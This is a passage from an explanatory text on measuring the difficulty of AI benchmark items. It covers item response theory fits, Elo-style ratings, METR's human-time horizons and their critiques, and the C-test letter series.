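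The zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. (The one-parameter model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.) A common convention gives the solvers' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difficulty of 1.3 is then 1.3 standard deviations above that group's average ability.

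### A comparison from which ability cancels out

The Rasch model has a property that failure rates lack. Take a solver of ability $\theta$ and two items with difficulties $b_1$ and $b_2$, and assume that, given the solver's ability, success on one item doesn't affect success on the other. The chance of solving only item 1 is

$$\sigma(\theta-b_1)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta-b_2)\big) = \frac{e^{\theta-b_1}}{(1+e^{\theta-b_1})(1+e^{\theta-b_2})}$$

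The chance of solving only item 2 has the same denominator, with $e^{\theta-b_2}$ on top. Now consider only solvers who got exactly one of the two right. The share of them who solved item 1 is

$$\frac{e^{\theta-b_1}}{e^{\theta-b_1}+e^{\theta-b_2}} = \frac{e^{-b_1}}{e^{-b_1}+e^{-b_2}} = \sigma(b_2-b_1)$$

The factor $e^{\theta}$ appears in every term and cancels, so the share doesn't depend on ability. With difficulties of 0 and 1, the share is $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. A solver of ability −2 solves only the easier item 11.4% of the time and only the harder one 4.2%. For a solver of ability 2, the figures are 23.7% and 8.7%. In both cases the easier item accounts for 73% of the single successes.

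An evaluator can use this to compare two items without knowing anyone's ability. If 731 solvers got only item 1 right and 269 got only item 2 right, the estimated gap in difficulty is the natural logarithm of 731/269, which is 1.0. Solvers who got both right or both wrong don't affect the estimate. A group of ability 5 would give the same ratio on average but a less precise estimate, because only about 2% of its members would solve exactly one of the items.

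### When the curves cross

The cancellation requires the items to have equal discrimination. If item U has discrimination $a=2$ and difficulty $b=0$, and item V has $a=0.5$ and $b=0.5$, then V is harder by the difficulty parameter.

| Solver's ability | Chance of solving U | Chance of solving V | U's share of single successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| −0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
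| 2 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Item U is by far the harder item for solvers of ability −2 and the easier one for solvers of ability 2. If a solver succeeds on only one of the two items, the logarithm of the odds that it was U is $1.5\,\theta + 0.25$, which still depends on the solver's ability $\theta$. A weak group and a strong group would therefore rank the two items in opposite orders, and each ranking would be correct for the group that produced it.

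Shi and Assunção's test for coding agents, described above, checks whether the chance of success falls from item to item in the same order for every solver. The Rasch model guarantees this. In the two-parameter model, this holds for all possible abilities only if all items have the same discrimination. Different guessing floors can also make the order differ between solvers. A four-option question of difficulty 1 is easier for a very weak solver than an open question of difficulty 0, because the solver can guess.

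### What "population-free" means

Psychometricians sometimes describe Rasch difficulties as population-free. If the model holds, the expected difference between two items' difficulties is the same whether the sample is weak or strong. But each difficulty still depends on the sample if zero is defined as the sample's average ability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* calls its fitted indicators "populational" because they depend on both the set of AI systems and the set of problems.

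The model must also hold for every group that the evaluator wants to compare. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if solvers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of solving it. If an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for language models, a person of ability 0.5 solves it 62% of the time, and a language model of the same ability 38% of the time. If the discriminations differ too, people's advantage can shrink or reverse as ability rises.

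A difference in pass rates is not enough to show DIF, because the groups may differ in ability, as the two groups of programming students described earlier may have. Test developers therefore compare solvers matched on ability, often by total score. Suppose that 40 people and 40 language models have the same total score, and that 30 of the people and 20 of the models solve an item. The odds of success are 3 to 1 for the people and 1 to 1 for the models, so the odds ratio is 3. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test for DIF, combines these ratios across all score bands, and a combined ratio far from 1 indicates DIF.

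Matching can only reveal items that are unusually hard for a group relative to the other items. If every item were one unit harder for language models than for people, the results would be the same as if the models were one unit less able. Test developers therefore need anchor items that they assume are equally hard for both groups. For people and AI models, that assumption is difficult to check with test results alone.

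### Twenty-five benchmarks fitted

Sun and colleagues fitted difficulties for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, agent tasks, logic, science, instruction-following and medicine. For 21 of them, they ran 12 language models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. To get a wide spread of ability, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item 4 to 32 times. The four agent benchmarks require stronger models, so for these they used published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 15 to 66 models and one run per item.

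They used the one-parameter model, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice items. They object to failure rates because these ignore the ability of the models that fail. But all 12 models attempted every item equally often, so on benchmarks without a guessing floor, the fitted difficulties should rank items in the same order as failure rates do. The fit mainly adds the distances between items, which the rest of their analysis depends on.

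Each fit has seven checks, and all 25 benchmarks passed all of them. Two test whether the results are so nearly all successes or all failures that they carry too little information. Another two measure how often reversals occur, one for the item reversals described earlier and the other for cases in which a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on the same item. The limit for each is 30%, so the logic benchmark with 29.2% of its item pairs reversed only just passed. The last three test whether the sampling procedure that computes the estimates had converged.

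Sun and colleagues also re-estimated the difficulties with each of the 12 models left out in turn. For every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91, so no one model dominates the estimates. Because each refit kept 11 of the 12 models, this doesn't test whether a different kind of population would give similar difficulties.

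Sun and colleagues tested the assumption of equal discrimination with the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model on how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. The one-parameter model scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter fits had sampling problems, so they rejected these fits as unreliable.

The one-parameter model may be favoured on most benchmarks because they have too few runs to justify a separate discrimination for each item, even if the discriminations do differ. The four benchmarks with 32 runs per item, all from mathematics competitions, are consistent with this. Three favoured the two-parameter model, and the fourth favoured the one-parameter model by only 4 points, where most other margins were in the hundreds or thousands. Results from larger panels also suggest that discriminations differ. *An Interpretable and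 Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* fits the two-parameter model to seven benchmarks, six of them with 2,211 language models each. The more the fitted discriminations vary within a benchmark, the less the ranking of models by fitted ability agrees with their ranking by average score. Crossing curves are probably common on real benchmarks, so the one-parameter difficulties are best read as averages for the panel that produced them.

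### How the mix of difficulties affects a comparison

Sun and colleagues also put a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of easy and hard items can distort a comparison between two models. They rescale the difficulties on each benchmark so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the difference between the two models' chances of success at difficulty $z$. The benchmark reports the average of $\Delta$ over its own items, $D_B$. The evaluator may care about a different mix of difficulties, $\mu$, for which the average would be $D_\mu$. If $\Delta$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, then

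$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that items must move along the scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the desired one. If $|D_\mu|$ is larger than $L \cdot W_1$, the benchmark ranks the two models in the same order as the desired mix would.

Suppose a benchmark has four items with difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the evaluator wants difficulties spread evenly, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The items have to move by 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, so $W_1$, the average move, is about 0.24. Suppose also that the better model's lead grows steadily from 0 percentage points at difficulty 0 to 50 at difficulty 1, so that $L = 0.5$. The better model then leads by 16 points on the benchmark and would lead by 25 on the even mix. The gap of 9 points is within the theorem's limit of 12. Because the lead on the even mix exceeds that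 limit, the benchmark must rank the two models in the same order as the even mix would.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a distance of 0.10 or more from an even spread of difficulty. The largest distance is 0.178, for the science benchmark ScienceQA, and MATH-500 has 0.164. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest choice for an evaluator who has no idea where on the scale two models differ, but they don't claim that benchmarks ought to be even. The result also depends on the scale. Difficulties that are evenly spread in IRT units are not evenly spread as failure rates, so an evaluator who gives equal weight to all difficulties on one scale favors some of them on the other.

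There is some evidence that the mix of difficulties matters in practice. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the difficulties more even, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. On three others it didn't change.

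### Gaps in the scale

A benchmark can also lack items in some range of difficulty. Suppose training raises a model's success rate by at least a fixed amount across a difficulty interval of width $w$. Sun and colleagues prove that if $w$ is no larger than the widest gap between neighbouring items, no statistical test on the benchmark can guarantee detecting the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, no matter how many runs it uses. If $w$ is larger than that gap, at least one item falls inside the interval, and a test with enough runs will detect the improvement.

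Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of 0.10 or more. The widest is 0.217, on a set of 40 competition problems. Small benchmarks naturally have wider gaps, but the gap is still 0.165 on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which the improvement fits entirely inside the gap. That can't happen under the IRT model behind the difficulties, because greater ability raises the chance of success on every item. If a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, its chance of success rises from 0.38 to 0.62 on an item of difficulty 0.5, from 0.08 to 0.18 on one of difficulty 2.5, and from 0.82 to 0.92 on one of difficulty −1.5. The single ability scale therefore can't describe an improvement that fits entirely inside the gap.

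Such improvements may exist. Sun and colleagues gave three models further training and tested each on a different set of 30 competition problems. Average scores rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 percentage points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. After they added one new item to each set to fill a gap, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically significant. For one item in 31 to have that effect, success on the new items must have risen by about 72, 84 and 100 points. Such a large rise on one item, with almost none on the other 30, could come from progress in a narrow band of difficulty or equally from practice on one kind of problem.

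The new items were rewritten versions of existing ones. Sun and colleagues had the original models attempt them, then estimated the items' difficulties while holding those models' abilities fixed. This put the new items on the old scale without refitting everything.

### What the rescaling to 0 and 1 hides

Rescaling removes the arbitrary zero and unit, so an evaluator can compare the shapes of two distributions, but it also removes the information about which benchmark is harder. Suppose that, on a common scale, the difficulties on one benchmark run from −3 to 1 and those on another from 0 to 4. An item rescaled to 0.5 had an original difficulty of −1 if it came from the first benchmark and 2 if it came from the second. A solver of ability 0.5 would solve the first item 82% of the time and the second 18% of the time. "Medium difficulty" therefore refers to an item's position within its own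 benchmark.

The same applies to the gaps. A gap of 0.10 is 0.4 units of ability on a benchmark whose difficulties span 4 units, but a full unit on one whose difficulties span 10. The difficulties of the easiest and hardest items, which set the ends of the scale, also tend to be the least certain, because nearly all models solve the easiest item and fail the hardest. If no model solves the hardest item, only the prior keeps its difficulty finite. A different prior could then move that end of the scale and change the rescaled position of every item in between.

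Undoing the rescaling wouldn't be enough to compare difficulties across benchmarks, because Sun and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately and used a different panel of solvers for the agent benchmarks. Putting two benchmarks on a common scale would require shared solvers or shared items, and the assumption that one ability accounts for performance on both.

### Items that stronger models get wrong

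Discrimination can be negative, which means more able solvers do worse on the item. Item C shows this pattern in the table of Ana, Ben and the two AI models. Model M solves the other four items but fails C, while the three solvers who do worse on the other items solve it. With only four solvers, this could easily be chance. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* notes that well-chosen items shouldn't have negative discrimination, so a clear case is a reason to inspect the item.

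One possible explanation is a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items, using results from 114 models. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the answer that the benchmark labels as better, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Land and Bikel used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling $d_i$:

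$$P_{ij} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

For an ordinary hard item, the ceiling is near 1, because a strong enough solver will get it right. For an item with a wrong key, even the strongest solvers rarely match the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with the ceiling fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the 874 items whose results were better explained by a ceiling of 0. In one of them, the key favours an answer claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

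Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled. Of all flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Most of these verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models. The figures are therefore less independent than they look, because the method also flags items on which strong models disagree with the key. Land and Bikel inspected the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes accepted the key on items that were subjective.

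Finding mislabelled items doesn't require the four-parameter model. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key gives 91.5% precision for the top 200. Neither method can distinguish a mislabelled item from one on which weak models guess at random and strong models all give the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for review.

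The audit implies that a high fitted difficulty can reflect an error in the answer key. IRT can help find such errors only if the solvers' results differ. All 17 models failed the *FinExam-10K* questions with missing tables, so those questions would give no information about discrimination. Land and Bikel likewise excluded from their fit the items on which every model gave the same answer.

The data also suggest that one ability scale doesn't suit all AI models equally well. The panel included six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. Compared with their average ability, these models did better at picking preferred answers and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. A factual item therefore tends to be harder for a reward model than for a general model of the same average ability.

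### Fitted difficulties and human levels on MATH-500

Researchers also compare fitted difficulties with other measures, such as the time people need or features of the item's text. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* used 140 language models released between July 2023 and September 2025 for its comparison, described earlier, with the human levels of MATH-500. The median fitted difficulty mostly rises with the level, but so does the spread within a level, so the human label is a less precise guide to an individual problem's fitted difficulty at level 5 than at level 1. Even with rising medians, many level 3 problems could be harder for the models than many level 5 problems.

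The paper suggests that the exceptions to the rising trend reflect a mismatch between what models find hard and what people find hard. The choice of formula could also contribute. The paper writes the two-parameter model as $a_i\theta_j + \beta_i$ inside the logistic function and reports $-\beta_i$ as the difficulty. This is the log-odds of failure for a solver whose ability is zero, so it depends on where the ability scale's zero is set.

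For example, items U and V have difficulties of 0 and 0.25 by this measure, so V is harder. If the zero of the ability scale moves down by two units, the difficulties become 4 and 1.25, and U is harder, although every predicted chance of success stays the same. The paper's theorem that the fit determines the order of the difficulties therefore holds only if the zero is fixed or the discriminations are equal. Some of the comparison with human levels may depend on which ability the fitting procedure happened to place at zero.

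### Ratings from matches between solvers and items

Chess ratings offer another way to compute much the same thing. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, treat each attempt as a match between a solver and an item. If the solver succeeds, its rating rises and the item's falls, and an unexpected result moves both ratings further than an expected one. The expected result for a solver with rating $R_a$ on an item with rating $R_t$ is

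$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_t-R_a)/400}}$$

This is the Rasch model in different units, with one unit of IRT difficulty equal to about 174 rating points. On ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs to classify, the best model is rated 2,035 and the hardest image 2,390, so the model's expected success rate on that image is 11.5%.

Across six datasets, the rank correlation between an item's rating and the solvers' average performance on it is between −0.97 and −1.00. *AGI-Elo* presents this as evidence that the ratings are reliable. But every solver attempted all or nearly all of the items, and when the table of results is complete, the Rasch model always ranks items by average performance. The correlations therefore show that the updating procedure works, but not that the ratings measure difficulty better than a failure rate would.

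The ratings also have an arbitrary zero, since every solver and item starts at 1,500 on each dataset. An item's rating measures its difficulty relative to the solvers that attempted its dataset, so a photograph and a coding problem both rated 2,000 may not be equally hard.

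## Time taken by people: METR's software tasks

Time has a fixed zero and unit, unlike ratings and fitted difficulties. If skilled people need 10 minutes for one item and 100 minutes for another, the second takes ten times as long, whatever else is on the test. The time people need for an item also stays the same when better AI models come out, and it can distinguish between two items that every model fails.

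METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures an item's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 items, and METR enlarged the set to 228 in January 2026. Sixty-six of these are single steps that take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 157 are problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from about a minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute item is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. The last five are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. METR calls the items "tasks" and groups similar ones into 79 families.

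### How an item gets its time

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the items. They receive the same instructions as the AI agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. About four people typically attempt each item, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 2 hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

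METR has no valid human time for 29% of the items, usually because too few people succeeded or nobody tried, so it uses an expert's estimate. Estimates are far more common among the long items. When METR (2026) released the 228-item version, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 items rated at eight hours or more.

The eight-hour research problems are timed differently, because people could keep improving their solutions indefinitely. METR told people to score as high as they could in eight hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who spent seven to nine hours. All these problems therefore have the same time, and only the required score can reflect differences in difficulty between them.

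### Leaving out the people who fail

Suppose four people attempt an item. Two finish, after 1 hour and 4 hours, and two stop at 8 hours without finishing. METR's rule leaves out the two failures and gives √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Those two would have needed more than 8 hours each, so the geometric mean for all four is above (1 × 4 × 8 × 8)^(1/4) = 4 hours, more than twice the figure from METR's rule.

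The error grows with the difficulty of the item. The table below assumes that everyone stops after eight hours and that people's times vary about as much as those of METR's contractors, with 80% of times within a factor of about three of the typical time.

| Typical time needed | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of those who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
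| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

The four items span an eightfold range of difficulty, but their recorded times differ by less than a factor of two, and no recorded time can exceed eight hours. An evaluator who saw only the last column would think the items were similar in difficulty. They differ clearly in the share of people who finish, which METR's figure does not include.

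Kwa and colleagues chose the rule because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the subject. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to an item where they expected to earn more. If a person quits after ten minutes, we learn only that the item would take her more than ten minutes. If the two failures in the example were of this kind, 2 hours might be about right.

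Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes recorded times too short, especially for the longer items, which often have a success rate below 50%. As a check, they calculated a time horizon for people, using METR's method for models. It came to about 1.5 hours, meaning that people failed about half of their attempts at items with that recorded time, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per item. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme caused so many of the failures.

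Taking failed attempts into account has a moderate effect on METR's results. In a reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that it raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor multiplies all horizons by that factor and leaves their growth rate unchanged, but if the factor grows with the length of the item, the growth rate can change too. METR may have introduced an error of this second kind by assigning stronger people to harder items, which would make those items look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

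### The 50% time horizon

An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time of the items that it should solve half the time. If $t_i$ is the human time of item $i$ and $h_j$ is the horizon of agent $j$, the chance of success is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta_j(\log_2 h_j - \log_2 t_i)\big)$$

This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. The slope $\beta_j$ varies by agent rather than by item. Because the difficulties come from human times, METR can fit each agent separately, so adding or removing other agents doesn't change an agent's horizon.

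Suppose an agent's fitted log-odds of success are $4.2 - 0.6\log_2 t$, where $t$ is the human time in minutes. The log-odds are zero when $\log_2 t = 7$, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The agent's chance of success is 77% on a 32-minute item and 23% on a 512-minute item. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, so $\log_2 t = 4.69$ and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

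A horizon of 128 minutes refers to the time people take, not the time the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the items they solve. An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between items that take people nearly the same time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour item. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the items that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

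Part of the remaining variation comes from features that Kwa and colleagues call "messiness". They scored the longer items on 16 such features, including whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the solver must work with a limited resource. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the item's length. They chose features they expected to trouble current models, so the link may be weaker for later models.

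### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The horizon formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 items with the results of 26 AI models. Their starting point was a version of METR's formula with one slope for all models. They then replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f$:

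$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t_i)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability. The curve is a spline, a smooth line built from short polynomial pieces, that can bend but cannot fall as time increases. All 26 models share the same curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI models in general.

Their second statistical model also lets items of equal human time differ in difficulty. Each item has a hidden difficulty $\theta_i$, which takes the place of $f(\log_2 t_i)$ in the formula above:

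$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

The term $\xi_{F(i)}$ is a shift shared by all items in a family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to the item. A 15-minute item that most models fail gets a high $\theta_i$, even if $f$ gives 15-minute items a low difficulty on average. This version also accounts for how repeated runs of one model on one item tend to have the same outcome. All runs agreed for 83% of model-item pairs, while the simpler formula would predict about 60%.

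The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, items that take people longer are barely harder for AI models.

Multiplying human time by the same factor therefore does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. As an invented example, suppose that difficulty rises by 0.1 per doubling of time between 2 and 30 minutes and by 0.6 per doubling elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings, but the first adds 0.33 to the difficulty and the second adds 2.0. A model with a 3-minute horizon would solve 42% of 30-minute items, while a model with a 30-minute horizon would solve only 12% of 5-hour items. The two increases look the same on METR's chart because its time axis is logarithmic.

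Nguyen and Fithian also asked how well human time predicts difficulty across the whole suite. They compared the variation in difficulty that human time explains (the signal) with the variation it doesn't (the noise). If human time and difficulty are each measured in standard deviations, a straight line with slope $r$ explains a share $r^2$ of the variation and leaves $1-r^2$ unexplained. The two shares are equal when $r = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so a steeper curve means more signal than noise. By this standard, human time is a good predictor over the whole suite but a weak one for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

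To check that the bend in the curve was not overfitting, they repeatedly hid the results for about a fifth of the task families, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden results. On average, both new versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside the 95% confidence interval that METR originally published. For the strongest models, the curves are nearly the same, so the correction affects estimates of past AI progress more than the latest horizons.

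Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the fitted abilities $\alpha_j$ to resemble times. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line therefore seems to estimate each model's ability well but sometimes to convert that ability poorly into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities themselves where the conversion is in doubt.

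Kwa and colleagues don't establish why the curve is flat. One possible reason is that people spend much of their time on short items getting oriented. In recordings of 50 human attempts that Kwa and colleagues watched, people working on items of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. If one item takes longer than another mainly because its instructions are longer, the extra minutes needn't make it harder for a model, which can read a page almost instantly.

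### METR's own doubts about the times

METR had examined some of the same problems before Nguyen and Fithian published their paper. Its March research note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) compared about a dozen ways of drawing the success curve. A single slope shared by all models predicted hidden results best, so Nguyen and Fithian started from it. METR had also tried splines, but with a separate one for each model. The note lists separating difficulty for models from human time as a reasonable change that METR did not attempt. Nguyen and Fithian's second model makes that change.

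The main concern in the note is noise in the human times. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of an item's true time, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors of that size, the items with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times are too high. The effect on horizons is uncertain, but METR's rough correction for noise lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, by 25–40% from about 12 hours.

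This bias is in the opposite direction to the bias from leaving out failed attempts. The two may largely affect different items, since failed attempts can be left out only for items that people attempted, while most of the longest items have an expert's estimate. Neither correction is precise enough for an evaluator to rely on their sum. METR concludes that the choice of items is probably a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult an item is for models.

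The 228 items are now too easy for the best models, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds items that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended items. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish items that take a person about a working week. Nguyen and Fithian had pointed out that the curve may not stay straight beyond the 30 hours their data covered. It could flatten again or become steeper, and a formula that assumes a straight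 line would not reveal the change.

### From model results back to human time

Timing people on week-long items is expensive, so it would be useful to infer the times from model results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose a way to do this. They put the results of many models on several benchmarks into one response matrix and fit a two-parameter IRT model, which gives every item a difficulty $b_i$. They then use the 170 items of METR's original suite, which have human times $t_i$, to fit a line:

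$$\log t_i = \text{slope} \times b_i + \text{intercept}$$

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. An item three units harder than a 10-minute item would take about 115 minutes (10 × 2.26³). Liu and colleagues can use the line to assign a human time to any item in the matrix, even if no person has attempted it.

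They tested the predictions on two benchmarks that include some information about human times. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the items into four ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The predictions matched these ranges better than estimates from two language models that had read the problem descriptions, and better than a simpler method based on failure rates. The ranges are estimates, though. When Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four items from the under-15-minute range, the items took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

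The other test used Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, each with a record of how long the first person to solve it took. The predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the recorded times, although 92.3% of them were between half and double the recorded time. This is possible if the recorded times don't vary much. A rough calculation, which assumes bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, suggests that guessing the same middling time for every problem would have put about 80% of the guesses within a factor of two. The times also mean something different from METR's, because a competition records the fastest solver's time and METR averages the times of everyone who succeeds.

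Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench items that no model solved because their fitted difficulties would be unreliable. The method therefore can't supply times for items that are too hard for current models, which are also the most expensive to time. Its estimates for the other items are fairly stable. When Liu and colleagues randomly removed half of the observed results, the new ranking of the items correlated at 0.97 with the original.

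That check doesn't test whether the line for METR's items also holds for other benchmarks. Only six models in the matrix have results on both METR's items and SWE-bench Verified, and only one, an early version of GPT-4o, has results on both METR's items and Cybench. More importantly, the method assumes that items equally hard for models take people equally long. Among the *Spelling Bee* words described earlier, "data" and "papa" are easy for people and very hard for models. Liu and colleagues' method would assign such items long human times, and no one could detect the mistake from the model results.

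The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found makes it even harder to infer human time from model results. If items that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, an item of that difficulty could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. A straight-line fit gives a single time for each difficulty, so it doesn't show this range. Most of the times that Liu and colleagues predict for SWE-bench Verified are between a minute and an hour, most commonly 4 to 15 minutes, so many of them fall in the range where model results are least informative about human time.

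Liu and colleagues also used their line to estimate how fast horizons grow, and found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's figure. The line comes from METR's human times, so this result is only partly independent of METR's, though they call it independent validation. Their theoretical argument for a straight line also starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

### When time can stand in for difficulty

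The time a person needs for an item depends on how much work it contains as well as how hard that work is. A person would need 1,000 hours to solve 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, but a solver who can do one of them can probably do the rest. METR counts such a set as a one-hour item attempted 1,000 times, and tries to include only items that don't split into independent pieces. Without such a rule, an examiner could raise an item's measured difficulty indefinitely by adding more problems of the same kind.

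The times also need to come from suitable people. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and a program's regular maintainers fix the same real problems in its code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem, which mainly required writing comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Three AI models failed it on all of about 30 runs, which would be surprising for a 5-minute item but not for a 93-minute one. Only a handful of problems were compared, but the results suggest that an item's difficulty for a model corresponds more closely to how long it takes a skilled newcomer than to how long it takes someone who knows the code.

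An item that takes people an hour can also be much harder for models in one field than in another. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface than for software work, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

Within one field, human time is informative only if models fail more often as it increases. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if this relationship is too weak, with a slope $\beta$ below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that slope, a model that solves half of all 10-minute items still solves 30% of 100-minute items. At 0.6, roughly the average for METR's original suite, it solves 12%. For some kinds of work, human time and model success have little connection. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation for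 questions about videos, and other researchers' similar result for a broad range of paid work.

METR applies its threshold to a whole benchmark, but a slope that is steep overall can be flat over part of the benchmark, as it is for METR's software items. An evaluator can be fairly confident that an item that takes people 5 hours is harder for an AI model than one that takes them 5 minutes, but times of 5 and 20 minutes give her little reason to expect either item to be harder.

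## Length and running time of the shortest explanation: letter series

Before an evaluator can use a failure rate or a human time, somebody has to attempt the item. The *C-test*, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, reverses this order. The solver sees the start of a letter series, much as in an IQ test, and has to give the next letter. A computer has already calculated the difficulty of the series from the letters alone. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three examples. (The rules in the last column are reconstructions.)

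| Difficulty | Series | Answer | A rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | go forward three letters each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | c a b, then d b c c, then e c d d d |

The difficulty figure combines the length and the running time of a program that prints the series.

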